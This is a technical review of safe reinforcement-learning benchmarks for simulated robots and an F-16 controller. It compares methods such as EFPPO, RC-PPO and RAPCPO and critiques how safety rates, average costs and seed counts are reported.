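R = (v · [−y, x]) / (1 + | √(x² + y²) − d |)

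where v is now its velocity as a vector, x and y give its position, and d is the radius of a circle around the origin. The numerator is large when the robot moves quickly around the origin, and the denominator is smallest when it is exactly on the circle. Without a safety rule the best path is the circle itself. But the robot incurs a cost whenever |x| is greater than a limit smaller than d, so the walls cut off the left and right sides of the circle. The best permitted path runs along the walls there, which keeps a successful robot close to the unsafe set.

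For a legged robot, it matters which part of the body a hazard zone applies to, because an Ant can have its torso outside a zone and two feet inside it. Ji and colleagues define a hazard as an area the robot must not enter, but their definition does not specify whether one foot counts as entering. A rule about the torso might be enough to keep a robot away from a person, but a robot avoiding a hole in the floor needs a rule about its feet.

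*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also extends Safety Gym. It includes eight ready-made robots, among them an Ant, a Hopper, a Humanoid, a two-legged Walker, two robot arms and a drone. Each test combines a task, a robot, and a number of constraints of one type. In Goal_Ant_8Hazards, for example, an Ant has to reach goals among eight hazard zones. GUARD provides 72 such combinations.

GUARD also distinguishes between *trespassable* and non-trespassable constraints, which the other suites leave implicit. A robot can go through a trespassable zone with only its score affected, whereas a non-trespassable object is solid and changes how the robot moves. Hazards are trespassable. *Ghosts*, which creep towards the robot, can be of either type, and the user can set their speed and the distance at which they begin to chase. In the three-dimensional versions, hazards and ghosts are floating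 spheres.

The walking bodies in GUARD differ from the standard ones. Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in navigation, so they fixed the Humanoid's arms, leaving it with six joint torques instead of the usual 17. Their Walker cannot collapse to the floor because its torso height is fixed. Their Hopper has five torques and So and Fan's has three, so a controller for one could not run on the other. A score for "Hopper" therefore means little unless the benchmark is named.

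Zhao and colleagues criticize Safety Gym for crude contact physics and replace its box with a ball, which is harder to push because it can roll away. Their claim that their constraints comprehensively cover the safety requirements of real-world applications is hard to accept, because their plans for future work include speed control, safety in tasks with a lot of physical contact, and more realistic robot models. Ji and colleagues more cautiously warn that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not transfer well to complex real applications, and they leave trials on physical robots to later work.

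### A bar for Hopper and a hurdle for HalfCheetah

In 2024 So and colleagues built two reach-avoid tasks in which a walking robot has to get past a single obstacle. In Safety Hopper the robot has to duck under a bar. With x and y for the horizontal position and height of its head, the unsafe set is

0.95 ≤ x ≤ 1.05 and y ≥ 1.3

The goal is to bring Hopper's head within 0.1 of the point (2.0, 1.4). Hopper therefore has to lower its head below 1.3 as it passes x = 1 and then raise it again.

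In Safety HalfCheetah the obstacle is on the ground. A state is unsafe if either foot, front or back, satisfies

2.45 < x < 2.55 and y < 0.25

so the robot has to lift each foot over a hurdle that is 0.10 long and 0.25 high. The goal is to bring the head within 0.2 of the point (5.0, 0.0). A head at height zero would be on the floor, but the standard HalfCheetah measures its torso's height from the starting position, so zero probably means normal standing height.

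Both tasks also penalize control effort. In HalfCheetah, the penalty at every step is the sum of the squared control inputs. In Hopper, it depends on p, the product of each joint's torque and speed, which is proportional to mechanical power. Each of the three joints adds a penalty of 0.15p² when |p| is above 0.4 and none when it is below.

So and colleagues describe both obstacles as static, but each is a region that the program checks at only one or two points of the body. For Hopper, it checks only the head and ignores the rest of the torso, the thigh, the lower leg and the foot. HalfCheetah could drag a knee or its belly through the hurdle, or slide across on its back with its feet in the air, and the run would still count as safe. A solid hurdle would stop or trip the robot in each case. The unsafe sets do not include falling either. In Safety Hopper the goal partly makes up for this,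 since a robot that has fallen over cannot easily get its head back up to 1.4.

There is also a mistake in the published definition of Safety HalfCheetah. The learning method relies on a function g that should be at or below zero in the goal and grow with distance from it. Outside the goal, So and colleagues give it as

g = 100 √((x − 2)² + (y − 1.4)²) − 20

where x and y describe the head. This measures the distance to (2, 1.4), although the goal is at (5, 0). For a head at height zero, g is about 224 at x = 0, falls to 120 at x = 2, and climbs to about 284 at x = 4.7, just outside the goal. An algorithm that tried to make g small would be drawn to a point half a metre short of the hurdle and would have little reason to cross it.

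The point (2, 1.4) is the centre of the Safety Hopper goal, so the most likely explanation is a copying error in the text. The high rate at which So and colleagues report reaching the goal in this task would also be surprising if they had trained their method with the printed function. Only the code that ran the experiments could confirm this.

Hopper's function has a smaller discrepancy. Outside the goal it is

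g = 100 √((x − 2)² + 100 (y − 1.4)²) − 40

Hopper's goal has a radius of 0.1, but at the right height, head positions up to 0.4 to either side of the centre count as arrival under the function g. For example, when Hopper's head is at (1.7, 1.4), it is 0.3 from the centre, but g is −10, which means the robot has arrived according to So and colleagues' general definition. Anyone who rebuilds the task has to decide which definition counts as success.

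### Crossing the hurdle between two checks

So and colleagues record safety with a flag that starts at −1 and changes permanently to +1 once the robot enters the unsafe set. The program updates the flag once per control step, using the state at the end of that step, so a foot that enters and leaves the unsafe set within one step does not change it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac's warning about the time between steps applies here.

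Suppose the control step is 0.05 seconds and a foot swings forward at 3 metres per second, less than 0.25 metres above the floor. The foot travels 0.15 metres per control step, but the zone is only 0.10 metres long. If the foot is at x = 2.44 at one check, it is at 2.59 at the next. Both positions are outside the zone, so the run continues as if the foot had cleared the hurdle.

How often this happens depends on where the foot is when the checks occur. At 3 m/s, a check detects the foot inside the zone in 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, of all low crossings. Detection is certain only if the foot's speed is below w/Δt, where w is the length of the zone and Δt is the time between checks. Here that limit is 2 m/s.

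HalfCheetah can easily go faster than that. Safety-Gymnasium sets its HalfCheetah speed limit at half the speed PPO reached, so PPO reached about 6.4 m/s, and a foot swinging forward moves faster than the body. The penalty on control effort may keep So and colleagues' controllers well below such speeds. Still, training does not discourage an unseen crossing, since it gets exactly the same score as a clean one.

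The size of the problem depends on the step length, which the published description gives only for the pendulum, at 0.05 seconds. The standard HalfCheetah in Gymnasium also uses a control step of 0.05 seconds, but So and colleagues rewrote all their environments in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, and may have changed that value. If Safety Hopper kept the 0.008-second step of So and Fan's earlier Hopper, it probably avoids the problem, because a body part would have to move faster than 12.5 m/s to cross a 0.10-metre zone undetected between steps.

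The standard HalfCheetah simulation divides each control step into five physics steps of 0.01 seconds. If the program checked the feet at every physics step, a foot moving at 3 m/s would travel only 0.03 metres between checks and could not cross the zone undetected. Alternatively, the designer could make the hurdle a solid object, so that the simulator would apply contact forces to whichever part of the robot hit it.

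## What the benchmark scores measure

Researchers usually sum up a controller's simulated runs in one or two numbers. Four scores are common in the F-16 and walking-robot tasks:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Safety rate | fraction of runs that never enter the unsafe set |
| Stabilize rate | fraction of runs that reach the goal region and are inside it for the last 50 steps |
| Reach rate | fraction of runs that enter the goal region without entering the unsafe set on the way |
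| Average total cost | safety cost summed over each run, averaged over runs and compared with a budget, commonly 25 |

So and Fan report the first two, So and colleagues report the reach rate, and Ji and colleagues report average total cost. "Cost" means different things in these papers. In Safety-Gymnasium it counts safety violations. A low cost is not evidence of safety in So and Fan's tasks, where cost is the accumulated distance from the goal, or in FixedWing, Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah, where it is control effort.

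### Runs that were both safe and stable

So and Fan check only the last 50 steps of each run, because no simulated run can show that a machine stays in the goal region forever. Those steps cover 2.5 seconds for the F-16 and 0.4 seconds for Hopper. The F-16's goal is a band of altitude 100 ft deep, so an aircraft descending through it at just under 40 ft per second would stay inside it for the whole 2.5 seconds. If the run ended as the aircraft left the band at 50 ft, it would count as both safe and stabilized, even though the aircraft would be a little over a second from the ground.

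Separate scores also leave open how many runs met both requirements. So and Fan's F-16 controller has a safety rate of 0.823 and a stabilize rate of 0.843. Out of 1,000 runs, 177 would be unsafe and 157 would not stabilize. If no run failed in both ways, 334 runs failed and 666 did everything right. If all 157 runs that did not stabilize were also unsafe, 823 did everything right. For a safety rate s and a stabilize rate g, the fraction that did both lies between

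max(0, s + g − 1) and min(s, g)

which here means between 66.6% and 82.3%.

The higher figure cannot be assumed, because an aircraft can break a safety rule and still be scored as stabilized. So and Fan also trained a controller with ordinary PPO and no safety penalty. It stabilized in 91.7% of runs but had a safety rate of zero, so every run that stabilized had broken a safety rule. The aircraft may have left the corridor and come back, or it may have exceeded the limits of the aerodynamic data, at which point the simulation stops. If the score is then calculated as though the aircraft stayed in its last state, an aircraft that exceeded those limits at 100 ft would appear to hold that altitude.

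The reach rate avoids this problem because a run counts only if it meets both conditions. However, it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. With a reach rate of 0.9, the robot could have crashed in the other tenth of the runs, or it could have stood still safely. Like reach-avoid tasks in general, the reach rate also excludes anything that happens after arrival.

### Starting states that no controller could save

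When So and Fan can calculate the control-invariant set, as they can for the cart on a rail, they draw starting states from it. A controller can keep the system safe from any state in this set, so the best possible safety rate is 1 and any shortfall is due to the controller being tested. For the F-16 and Hopper, they draw from a "crude box estimate", a range for each state variable, which may include states from which no controller could keep the system safe.

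The cart shows how much this can matter. With the wall at p = 1, the cart can stop in time only if p + v²/2 ≤ 1. Suppose the starting position is random between 0 and 1, and the starting speed is random between 0 and some maximum V. As long as V is no more than √2, the fraction of starting states that a perfect controller can save is

(1/V) ∫₀ⱽ (1 − v²/2) dv = 1 − V²/6

Raising only the box's maximum speed lowers the perfect controller's safety rate from 96% at 0.5 to 83% at 1 and 67% at 1.4.

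The F-16's 82.3% safety rate could therefore be close to the best possible or well below it. A more cautious version of So and Fan's controller, tested on the same box of starting states, stayed safe in 85.6% of runs, though it rarely stabilized the aircraft. Allowing for sampling error, at least that fraction of the starting states can be kept safe for the length of a run, so at least 3 percentage points of the main controller's failures were avoidable. The remaining failures, about 14% of runs, may or may not have been avoidable.

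Researchers could learn more by starting every controller from the same states and comparing them run by run, since one controller's success from a state proves that failure from that state was avoidable. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, reset their test runs with a fixed list of random seeds, the numbers that initialize a program's random choices. But *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) notes that another suite, Bullet Safety-Gym, does not reproduce the same starting states when given the same seeds.

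Starting states can also differ between two versions of the same task. So and colleagues rebuilt PointGoal, a navigation task from Safety Gym, and allowed the robot to start inside a hazard zone, which the original does not allow. They define such a run as unsafe from the start, so even a perfect controller would have a reach rate below 1.

### An average under budget

In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks that Tetteh and Fleming tested, a run lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. In tasks where a violation adds 1 to the cost at each step, a robot can spend 2.5% of a full run in violation and still meet the budget. Ji and colleagues divide the average cost by 25, so any result up to 1 passes.

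Tetteh and Fleming give an example of what the average can hide. A controller has no violations in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average is 10, well within the budget, although one run in ten has four times the permitted cost. The table compares it with a second controller that has a cost of 10 in every run:

| | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
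| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
| Safety rate | 90% | 0% |
| Runs over a budget of 25 | 10% | 0% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | 100 | 10 |

The average treats the two controllers as equal, although the first is clearly better wherever any violation is a disaster.

An average cost is even less suitable when a violation ends the run. Suppose an F-16 task assigned a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and stopped on impact. A controller that crashed every time would have an average cost of 1, far below the budget of 25.

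The last row of the table is a measure called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming test each controller for 100 runs, sort the costs from lowest to highest, and average the last ten:

CVaR = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst runs (CVaR) was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those controllers also exceeded the budget on average, so their failures would have been visible in the usual score. The clearest exception was constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep the average within budget at every update. On PointGoal its average cost was 19, but its worst runs averaged 139. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that most of their results rest on three training runs, and that each CVaR figure comes from only ten test runs. Their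 results for walking robots were better, and several methods kept even the worst runs within budget.

A controller can meet a benchmark's cost budget without a safety method, so meeting the budget does not always mean that such a method has worked. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight task families, a controller counts as safe if its average cost is below 25. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, met this budget in two of the eight easiest tasks, and in one of them it earned the highest reward of any method that did so.

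Some scores depend on when the run stops. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of results from a library of safe-learning methods, includes two methods that end a run early because of violations. On several navigation tasks, their average cost is exactly 25.00, with a spread of 0.00, probably because every run stopped when its cost reached the limit. These controllers meet a limit of "at most 25" but would fail the CRAX rule of "below 25".

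### How often and how badly

Average cost reflects both how many runs went badly and how badly they went. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately reports how often runs exceed their cost budget and by how much. In its Ant task, one method exceeded the budget in 18.4% of runs, by about 12 on average, while another exceeded it in 35.6% of runs, by about 6. The average excess across all runs was therefore about 2.2 for both methods. On HalfCheetah, the method with the lower average cost went over budget more often.

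*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* counts a run as a violation if its safety cost exceeds the budget, and as a catastrophe if the cost exceeds four times the budget. In a car task, PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts the weight on safety cost during training, had violations in 20.8% of runs and catastrophes in 13.2%, so nearly two thirds of the violations were also catastrophes.

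Neither measure shows how severe a violation is at a single step. In Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, a robot slightly over the limit incurs the same cost per step as one moving at twice the limit. Some CRAX tasks use a graded cost instead. In one of them, a two-legged walker incurs more cost the deeper its foot goes into a hazard zone. A graded cost gives more information about each step, but a total of 25 no longer corresponds to a fixed number of unsafe steps.

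### Too few training runs

Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds can produce one good controller and one bad one. Testing one controller many times measures only that controller, so researchers also need to repeat the training. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in their comparison 20 times on eight tasks to see how many repetitions a reliable result needs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. Adding more seeds helped only a little. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was misleadingly narrow because the first few runs happened to score similarly.

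Even so, three to five seeds are common. OmniSafe's published script uses five. In OmniSafe's table, PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 21.72 on CarGoal, another navigation task, with a spread of 32.06. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that large means some results were well above the limit of 25, even though the average was below it.

Some evidence supports using small samples. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared results from three and six seeds and found that the trends largely held. On a drone task, however, the spread in cost across three seeds (1.18) was larger than the average cost (0.68), on a scale where 1 is the limit.

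Tomilin and colleagues address this with faster simulation. They estimate that their full set of experiments, most of which use ten seeds, takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would take nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

### Budgets and settings that favour one method

A comparison also depends on how researchers set up the rival methods. In their reach-avoid experiments, So and colleagues set the CMDP methods' limits on control effort at a tenth, a third and all of the average effort their own controller used. Reaching the goal may have been impossible under the lowest limit, so a low reach rate there is weak evidence against the algorithm.

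So and colleagues considered whether badly chosen settings explained their method's advantage. They trained ordinary PPO with 75 combinations of reward settings, and their method beat the best trade-offs between reach rate and effort that PPO achieved. They also constructed a small example in which no choice of weights or budget leads a CMDP method to the best solution. The example supports their claim that the problem lies in the CMDP formulation itself, but the 75 combinations tested only PPO, not the competing methods whose budgets are in question.

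General training settings can matter as much as safety settings. On a robot block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's limit on the size of each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of three safe-learning methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them ahead of a method that had previously beaten them. Two of those methods kept their average cost close to the budget under most of the settings tried. On this evidence, training settings affect reward rankings more than they affect whether those two methods meet the budget.

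### Violations during training

A score measured after training leaves out the controller's failures during training. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports training and test crashes separately, and in one setting the averages are 124 in training and 0.7 in testing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports a running total of violations throughout training, averaged over ten seeds.

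Figures for violations during training, which Ray and colleagues had already recommended reporting, matter most for a machine that learns on real hardware. Tomilin and colleagues include them in an appendix, alongside tests with stricter and looser budgets. They have not addressed the criticism of averages, because they use only expected total cost and do not explore other definitions of safety, which they list as a limitation.

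## Simulation experiments: how well learned controllers stay safe

A safe controller must reach its goal and stay out of the unsafe set. A reinforcement-learning algorithm optimizes a single number, so researchers have tried several ways of combining these two requirements into one. On the F-16 corridor and the Hopper task, one of these methods produced controllers that met both requirements in most runs, while another produced controllers that stayed fairly safe but almost never settled at the goal.

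### A fixed penalty

In the tasks that So and Fan built, each step has a cost l(x), which grows with the distance from the goal, and a safety value h(x), which is positive inside the unsafe set. The simplest method is to train an ordinary PPO controller to minimize the total over the run of

l(x) + λ · max(0, h(x))

The designer chooses the penalty weight λ before training and leaves it alone.

The right penalty weight is hard to find, and a weight that works on one system can fail on another. So and Fan tried weights of 0, 1 and 10. On a cart with limits on its position and speed, a weight of 1 kept 61% of runs safe and a weight of 10 kept all of them safe. On the F-16, a weight of 1 kept 66% of runs safe and a weight of 10 kept none safe. They suspect that the very large penalties made training unstable.

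### A multiplier that adjusts itself

A *Lagrange multiplier* method uses the same expression but changes λ during training. The algorithm alternates between improving the controller for the current λ and updating λ. It raises λ when the average violation is above the allowed limit and lowers it when the violation is below the limit. If all goes well, λ settles at a weight just large enough to meet the limit, so nobody has to guess it.

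So and Fan set the limit on violations to zero, so λ can never fall. It stops rising only when the controller has eliminated every violation, which is impossible if some runs start in states from which no controller could avoid one.

The cart from the first section, starting at p = 0.8 with v = 0.7, cannot stop before the wall at p = 1. Suppose the simulation lets it roll past the wall. Even with the motor pushing back at full force, the cart goes 4.5 centimetres too far before it returns, and at ten steps per second its violations add up to 0.175. If one start in ten is like this, the average violation is at least 0.0175 after every update, however good the controller is, so λ never stops growing.

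Dividing the whole expression by 1 + λ keeps the corrections at a reasonable size when λ is large, but it shrinks the part that concerns the goal to almost nothing. CPPO, the multiplier method that So and Fan tested, also adjusts λ with a PID rule, which responds to the current violation, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Such a rule can damp swings in λ, but in these experiments λ only rose, and So and Fan found that the rule's three settings changed only how fast it rose.

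### A budget for reaching the goal

So and Fan's own method, EFPPO, rewrites the problem in what mathematicians call *epigraph form*. It introduces a number z, a budget for the total cost l. This is a different kind of budget from the one in a CMDP, which limits safety violations. Here z limits how much distance from the goal the controller may accumulate over the run. For a starting state x₀ and a budget z, the controller has to minimize

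max{ maxₖ h(xₖ), Σₖ l(xₖ) − z }

The first term is the worst safety value in the run, and the second is how far the run exceeds its budget. If the larger of the two is zero or less, the run was safe and stayed within budget. The best controller achieves this with the smallest z.

An invented example shows how z steers the choice. Suppose three controllers are available from some starting state:

| Controller | Total cost | Worst h | Value at z = 0 | Value at z = 3 | Value at z = 12 |
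|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Careful | 3 | −0.05 | 3 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Timid | 10 | −0.20 | 10 | 7 | −0.20 |

With no budget, the hasty controller has the lowest value, although it breaks the safety rule. With a budget of 12, the timid controller has the lowest value, because cost no longer matters and it stays furthest from the unsafe set. The smallest budget at which any controller's value reaches zero is 3, and this budget correctly selects the careful controller.

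In the first of two training stages, the network receives the state and a cost budget, z. Each run starts with a random z, and the cost of each step is subtracted from it, so a single network learns how to behave under any budget. In the second stage, the algorithm searches for the smallest sufficient z at many sampled states and trains another network to predict it. The finished controller uses this second network to predict z for its current state, and the first network then chooses an action based on the state and z.

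Starting states from which failure is unavoidable do much less damage to training here, because z only shifts a term up or down and does not multiply anything. For the cart that is bound to fail, the value cannot drop below 0.045, whatever the budget. The network learns this value, and training from the other starting states continues as before.

### The 2023 scores on the F-16 and Hopper

So and Fan ran all these methods on both tasks:

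| Method | F-16 safety rate | F-16 stabilize rate | Hopper safety rate | Hopper stabilize rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.917 | 0.000 | 0.893 |
| PPO, penalty of 1 | 0.657 | 0.742 | 0.676 | 0.661 |
| PPO, penalty of 10 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Multiplier (CPPO) | 0.827 | 0.012 | 0.724 | 0.087 |
| Budget (EFPPO) | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.843 |

On the F-16, the multiplier and budget methods were equally safe for practical purposes, but the multiplier controller had learned to do little more than stay in the corridor, and the budget method stabilized the aircraft 70 times as often.

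The limits from the previous section show that EFPPO had the highest share of runs that were both safe and stable on both tasks, regardless of how much the safety and stability failures overlapped. On the F-16, at least 66.6% of EFPPO's runs were both safe and stable, compared with at most 65.7% for PPO with a penalty of 1. On Hopper, EFPPO's minimum was 67.6% and the penalty method's maximum was 66.1%. The multiplier method's maximum was 1.2% on the F-16 and 8.7% on Hopper.

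Its lead over the penalty is less certain than its lead over the multiplier. So and Fan tried only two penalty weights above zero, and a weight of 3 or 0.5 might have done better than 1. They also report only one result for each method, without the spread across training runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

The F-16 results also include EFPPO controllers that use the same z for every start. With z = 0, the controller was safe in 79.2% of runs and stabilized in 83.7%. Choosing z separately for each state raised these rates slightly, to 82.3% and 84.3%, so EFPPO had most of its advantage over the fixed penalty before the second stage of training. The cautious version from the previous section used z = 1.8. It was safe in 85.6% of runs but, like the timid controller in the example, rarely stabilized, doing so in only 2.2%.

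One possible cause of the main controller's avoidable failures is the network that predicts z, which So and Fan blame for the controller's slightly lower safety rate. Another is discounting. In training, they multiplied both cost and safety values by 0.97 for every step into the future. The F-16 controller acts every 0.05 seconds, so a violation five seconds ahead counted only about 5% as much as an immediate one. An aircraft may need to start recovering that early, and small errors in the network could easily hide such a small difference in value. So and Fan report no experiment with other discount factors.

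### Speed limits, where the multiplier works

The same multiplier method does well on Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks. OmniSafe trained it for ten million steps under a cost limit of 25, alongside ordinary PPO, which ignores the limit. Each unit of cost is one step above the speed threshold:

| Body | PPO reward | PPO cost | Multiplier reward | Multiplier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,337 | 550 | 1,713 | 9.0 |
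| HalfCheetah | 6,922 | 919 | 2,838 | 8.1 |
| Ant | 5,978 | 958 | 3,213 | 14.3 |
| Humanoid | 9,116 | 960 | 6,579 | 3.8 |

Average cost was within the limit for all four bodies. The controllers earned 27% to 59% less reward than PPO. This is unsurprising because the reward is mostly for speed, and the speed limit is half the speed that PPO once reached.

These tasks lack both conditions that drove λ up on the F-16. The limit is above zero, and a robot going too fast can always slow down, so the average violation can fall below the limit and λ can come down. The cart result also fits this explanation, because all of the cart's starts were savable and So and Fan's multiplier controller was safe and stable in every run, even with a limit of zero.

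This supports So and Fan's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the cart and the speed tasks are also easier than the corridor. A direct test would retrain the multiplier method on the F-16, using only starting states from which some controller has already stayed safe. If λ still grew without limit, starting states from which no controller can stay safe could not be the whole explanation.

Other methods in OmniSafe's results were less dependable. A simpler multiplier rule without the PID terms earned an average reward of 962 on Hopper with a spread of 753, so some of its training runs must have gone badly. P3O, a penalty-based method, had an average cost of 126 on Humanoid with a spread of 194. Ending each training run early because of violations was crude but effective on most bodies. Combined with PPO, it brought Humanoid's cost to zero with a reward of 6,321, 4% below the multiplier's.

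### The reach-avoid recursion

A reach-avoid task ends on arrival, so adding up the distance from the goal over an endless run makes little sense. The usual approach instead gives each state a value V, which it computes backwards from the next state's value:

V(xₜ) = max{ h(xₜ), min{ g(xₜ), V(xₜ₊₁) } }

Here g is zero or negative in the goal and positive elsewhere. The inner part takes the better of two options, being at the goal now or getting there later. The outer part overrides this if the present state is unsafe. A start with V at or below zero leads to the goal without a violation on the way. For example:

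| Step | g | h | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The machine reaches the goal at step 2 and crashes at step 3. The run still counts as a success, with a value of −1 at step 0, because the recursion excludes everything after arrival. If h had been 2 at step 1, the value at steps 1 and 0 would have been 2, and the run would have counted as a failure.

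In 2021, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues combined this kind of recursion with reinforcement learning on systems with up to six state variables. Their method finds a controller that reaches the goal safely but ignores the control effort this takes. In 2024, So and colleagues accounted for effort with a method called RC-PPO. They extended the state with the safety flag described earlier and a budget z, from which each step's control effort is subtracted. A run succeeds if, at some moment, the machine is at the goal, the flag shows no violation and the budget is not negative. The smallest starting budget that allows success equals the lowest possible effort. RC-PPO thus reuses EFPPO's idea, with the budget now covering control effort.

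### Lower effort at similar reach rates

So and colleagues compared RC-PPO with other methods twice. In the first comparison, the other methods received a reward only when they reached the goal, and most of them rarely reached it. This setup favored RC-PPO because it learns from g, which gives the distance to the goal at every step.

In the second comparison, the competing methods also received a reward for getting closer to the goal. RC-PPO's reach rates were then similar to those of the best competing methods, and its total effort was up to 57% lower. The gain is therefore in efficiency, and using less effort does not in itself make a controller safer.

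To argue that no weighting of reward and effort can work, So and colleagues use a small example with two starting states, A and B. From A, the machine can reach one goal with an effort of 10 or another with an effort of 20. From B, it can reach a goal with an effort of 30 or give up with no effort. The best controller chooses the lower-effort goal from A and still goes to the goal from B.

In the example, the low-cost goal from A earns a reward of 10, while the high-cost goal from A and the goal from B each earn 20. The controller will choose the low-cost goal from A only if the weight on cost is above 1, and will pursue the goal from B only if the weight is below 2/3, so no single weight produces both behaviors.

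The proof depends on giving the higher-cost goal twice the reward. If each of the three goals earned a reward of 20, any weight between 0 and 2/3 would produce the best controller, and so would a cost limit of 20. So and colleagues concede that a suitable reward exists but say that finding it requires knowing the best controller in advance. Giving every goal the same reward requires no such knowledge. They also tried 75 reward settings for PPO, and none matched RC-PPO, which is better evidence that weighted sums have trouble on the actual tasks.

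The random-noise test used a version of the pendulum with no unsafe set, so it measured whether controllers reached the goal and with how much effort, but not whether they stayed safe. At the larger noise setting, RC-PPO still reached the goal every time, but its effort rose from 35 to 133. For PPO with a light weight on effort, it rose from 98 to 150, so RC-PPO lost most of its advantage.

So and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires deterministic dynamics, which rules out domain randomization. They also note that two controllers that both miss the goal can get the same value even if only one of them was unsafe, so the method does not favor the safe failure when the goal is out of reach.

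### Adding randomness

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption of predictable dynamics. They presented their method, RAPCPO, at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The designer sets a probability p, and the controller should reach the goal safely with at least that probability at the lowest cost. The recursion becomes

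V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ · E[V(x′)] } }

where x′ is the random next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. For some positive number M, g is −M in the goal and positive elsewhere, while h is M in the unsafe set and −M everywhere else. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever V is negative,

probability of reaching the goal safely ≥ −V(x) / M

The bound is correct but often far too low. If the next step from a state leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to a crash with probability 0.2, the weighted average of −M and M is −0.6M, so the bound is about 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8. Discounting lowers the bound further on long runs. With the γ of 0.999 that Pan and colleagues use, a controller certain to reach the goal after 500 steps gets a bound of only 0.61.

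To correct for the discounting, they divide the bound by the average discount over successful runs. The result is closer to the true probability but, as they acknowledge, is no longer a guaranteed minimum. RAPCPO trains with this corrected estimate and a threshold of 0.5, and it approximates V with a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the finished controllers, and the evidence for their reliability is the number of successes in test runs.

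The parameter p also does not work like a probability that a designer can specify. In Safety Hopper, the robot stayed almost still with p at 0. Every setting from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high reach rate at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose steeply and the reach rate hardly changed.

Pan and colleagues reused the tasks from the 2024 study. They added 10% Gaussian noise to the controller's actions in Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah and left FixedWing without noise:

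| Task | RAPCPO reach rate | RAPCPO average cost | RC-PPO average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixedWing | 88% | 36.8 | 56.7 |
| Safety Hopper | 94% | 43.2 | 65.2 |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 80% | 42.7 | 71.5 |

RAPCPO cut RC-PPO's cost by 34% to 40%. On FixedWing it also reached the goal more often after the same amount of training, in 88.7% of runs against 74.0%. (Reach rates this high are further evidence that the code does not use FixedWing's definition as printed.)

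The difference in reach rates seems to be mostly a matter of training time. Pan and colleagues also trained RC-PPO for twice as long, and they list each method's average cost for successful runs, failed runs and all runs. If every run belongs to one of the two groups, these averages reveal the share of successes. For RC-PPO on FixedWing the costs are 54.09, 74.09 and 56.72, which gives

(74.09 − 56.72) / (74.09 − 54.09) ≈ 0.87

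That is so far above 74% that the costs probably come from the longer training. The same calculation gives 0.89 for RAPCPO. On Hopper, RC-PPO gets 0.92 and RAPCPO 0.91, and on HalfCheetah they get 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. By these figures, RAPCPO learns faster and uses less effort but is no more reliable than an RC-PPO controller with enough training. Pan and colleagues' claim of consistently higher success rates holds only when both methods get equal training.

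HalfCheetah still failed in about one run in five. The noise resembled the errors of an imprecise motor, which change direction at every step and so partly cancel out. The experiment did not include changes such as a heavier torso or a slippery floor, which would affect the robot in the same way throughout a run.

### Knowing which starts are safe

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) directly addresses the problem of lost starts. Its method, SSM, learns to estimate the worst future value of h under the safest possible control. Where the estimate is zero or less, SSM trains the controller to increase reward using only actions estimated to be safe. Where the estimate is positive, it trains the controller to minimise the violation instead. The controller therefore still has a useful objective when an aircraft can't avoid a violation, and no multiplier has to grow because of such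 cases.

SSM also uses a different form of controller, a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers into an action in five steps. PPO controllers normally have one preferred action with some random spread around it. If a small drone can pass an obstacle on either side, the average of the two actions leads straight into the obstacle. With the diffusion policy, Li and colleagues' simulated drone sometimes went left and sometimes right from nearly the same position.

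They tested SSM on an F-16 task much like the 2023 corridor and retrained EFPPO and three other methods for comparison. Each method predicted whether its controller would stay safe from each starting state, and a simulated run checked each prediction. If a method predicts that 600 of 1,000 starting states are safe and 30 of those runs turn out unsafe, its *precision* is 95% (570 of 600) and its *coverage* is 60% (600 of 1,000). Precision should be read alongside coverage because a method can raise its precision by predicting safety only for the easiest starting states.

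Such a prediction would be more useful to an engineer than a plain safety rate, which counts a controller's mistakes together with failures that no controller could have avoided from the same starting state. If the prediction were reliable, another system could take over before the aircraft entered a state that the controller could not handle.

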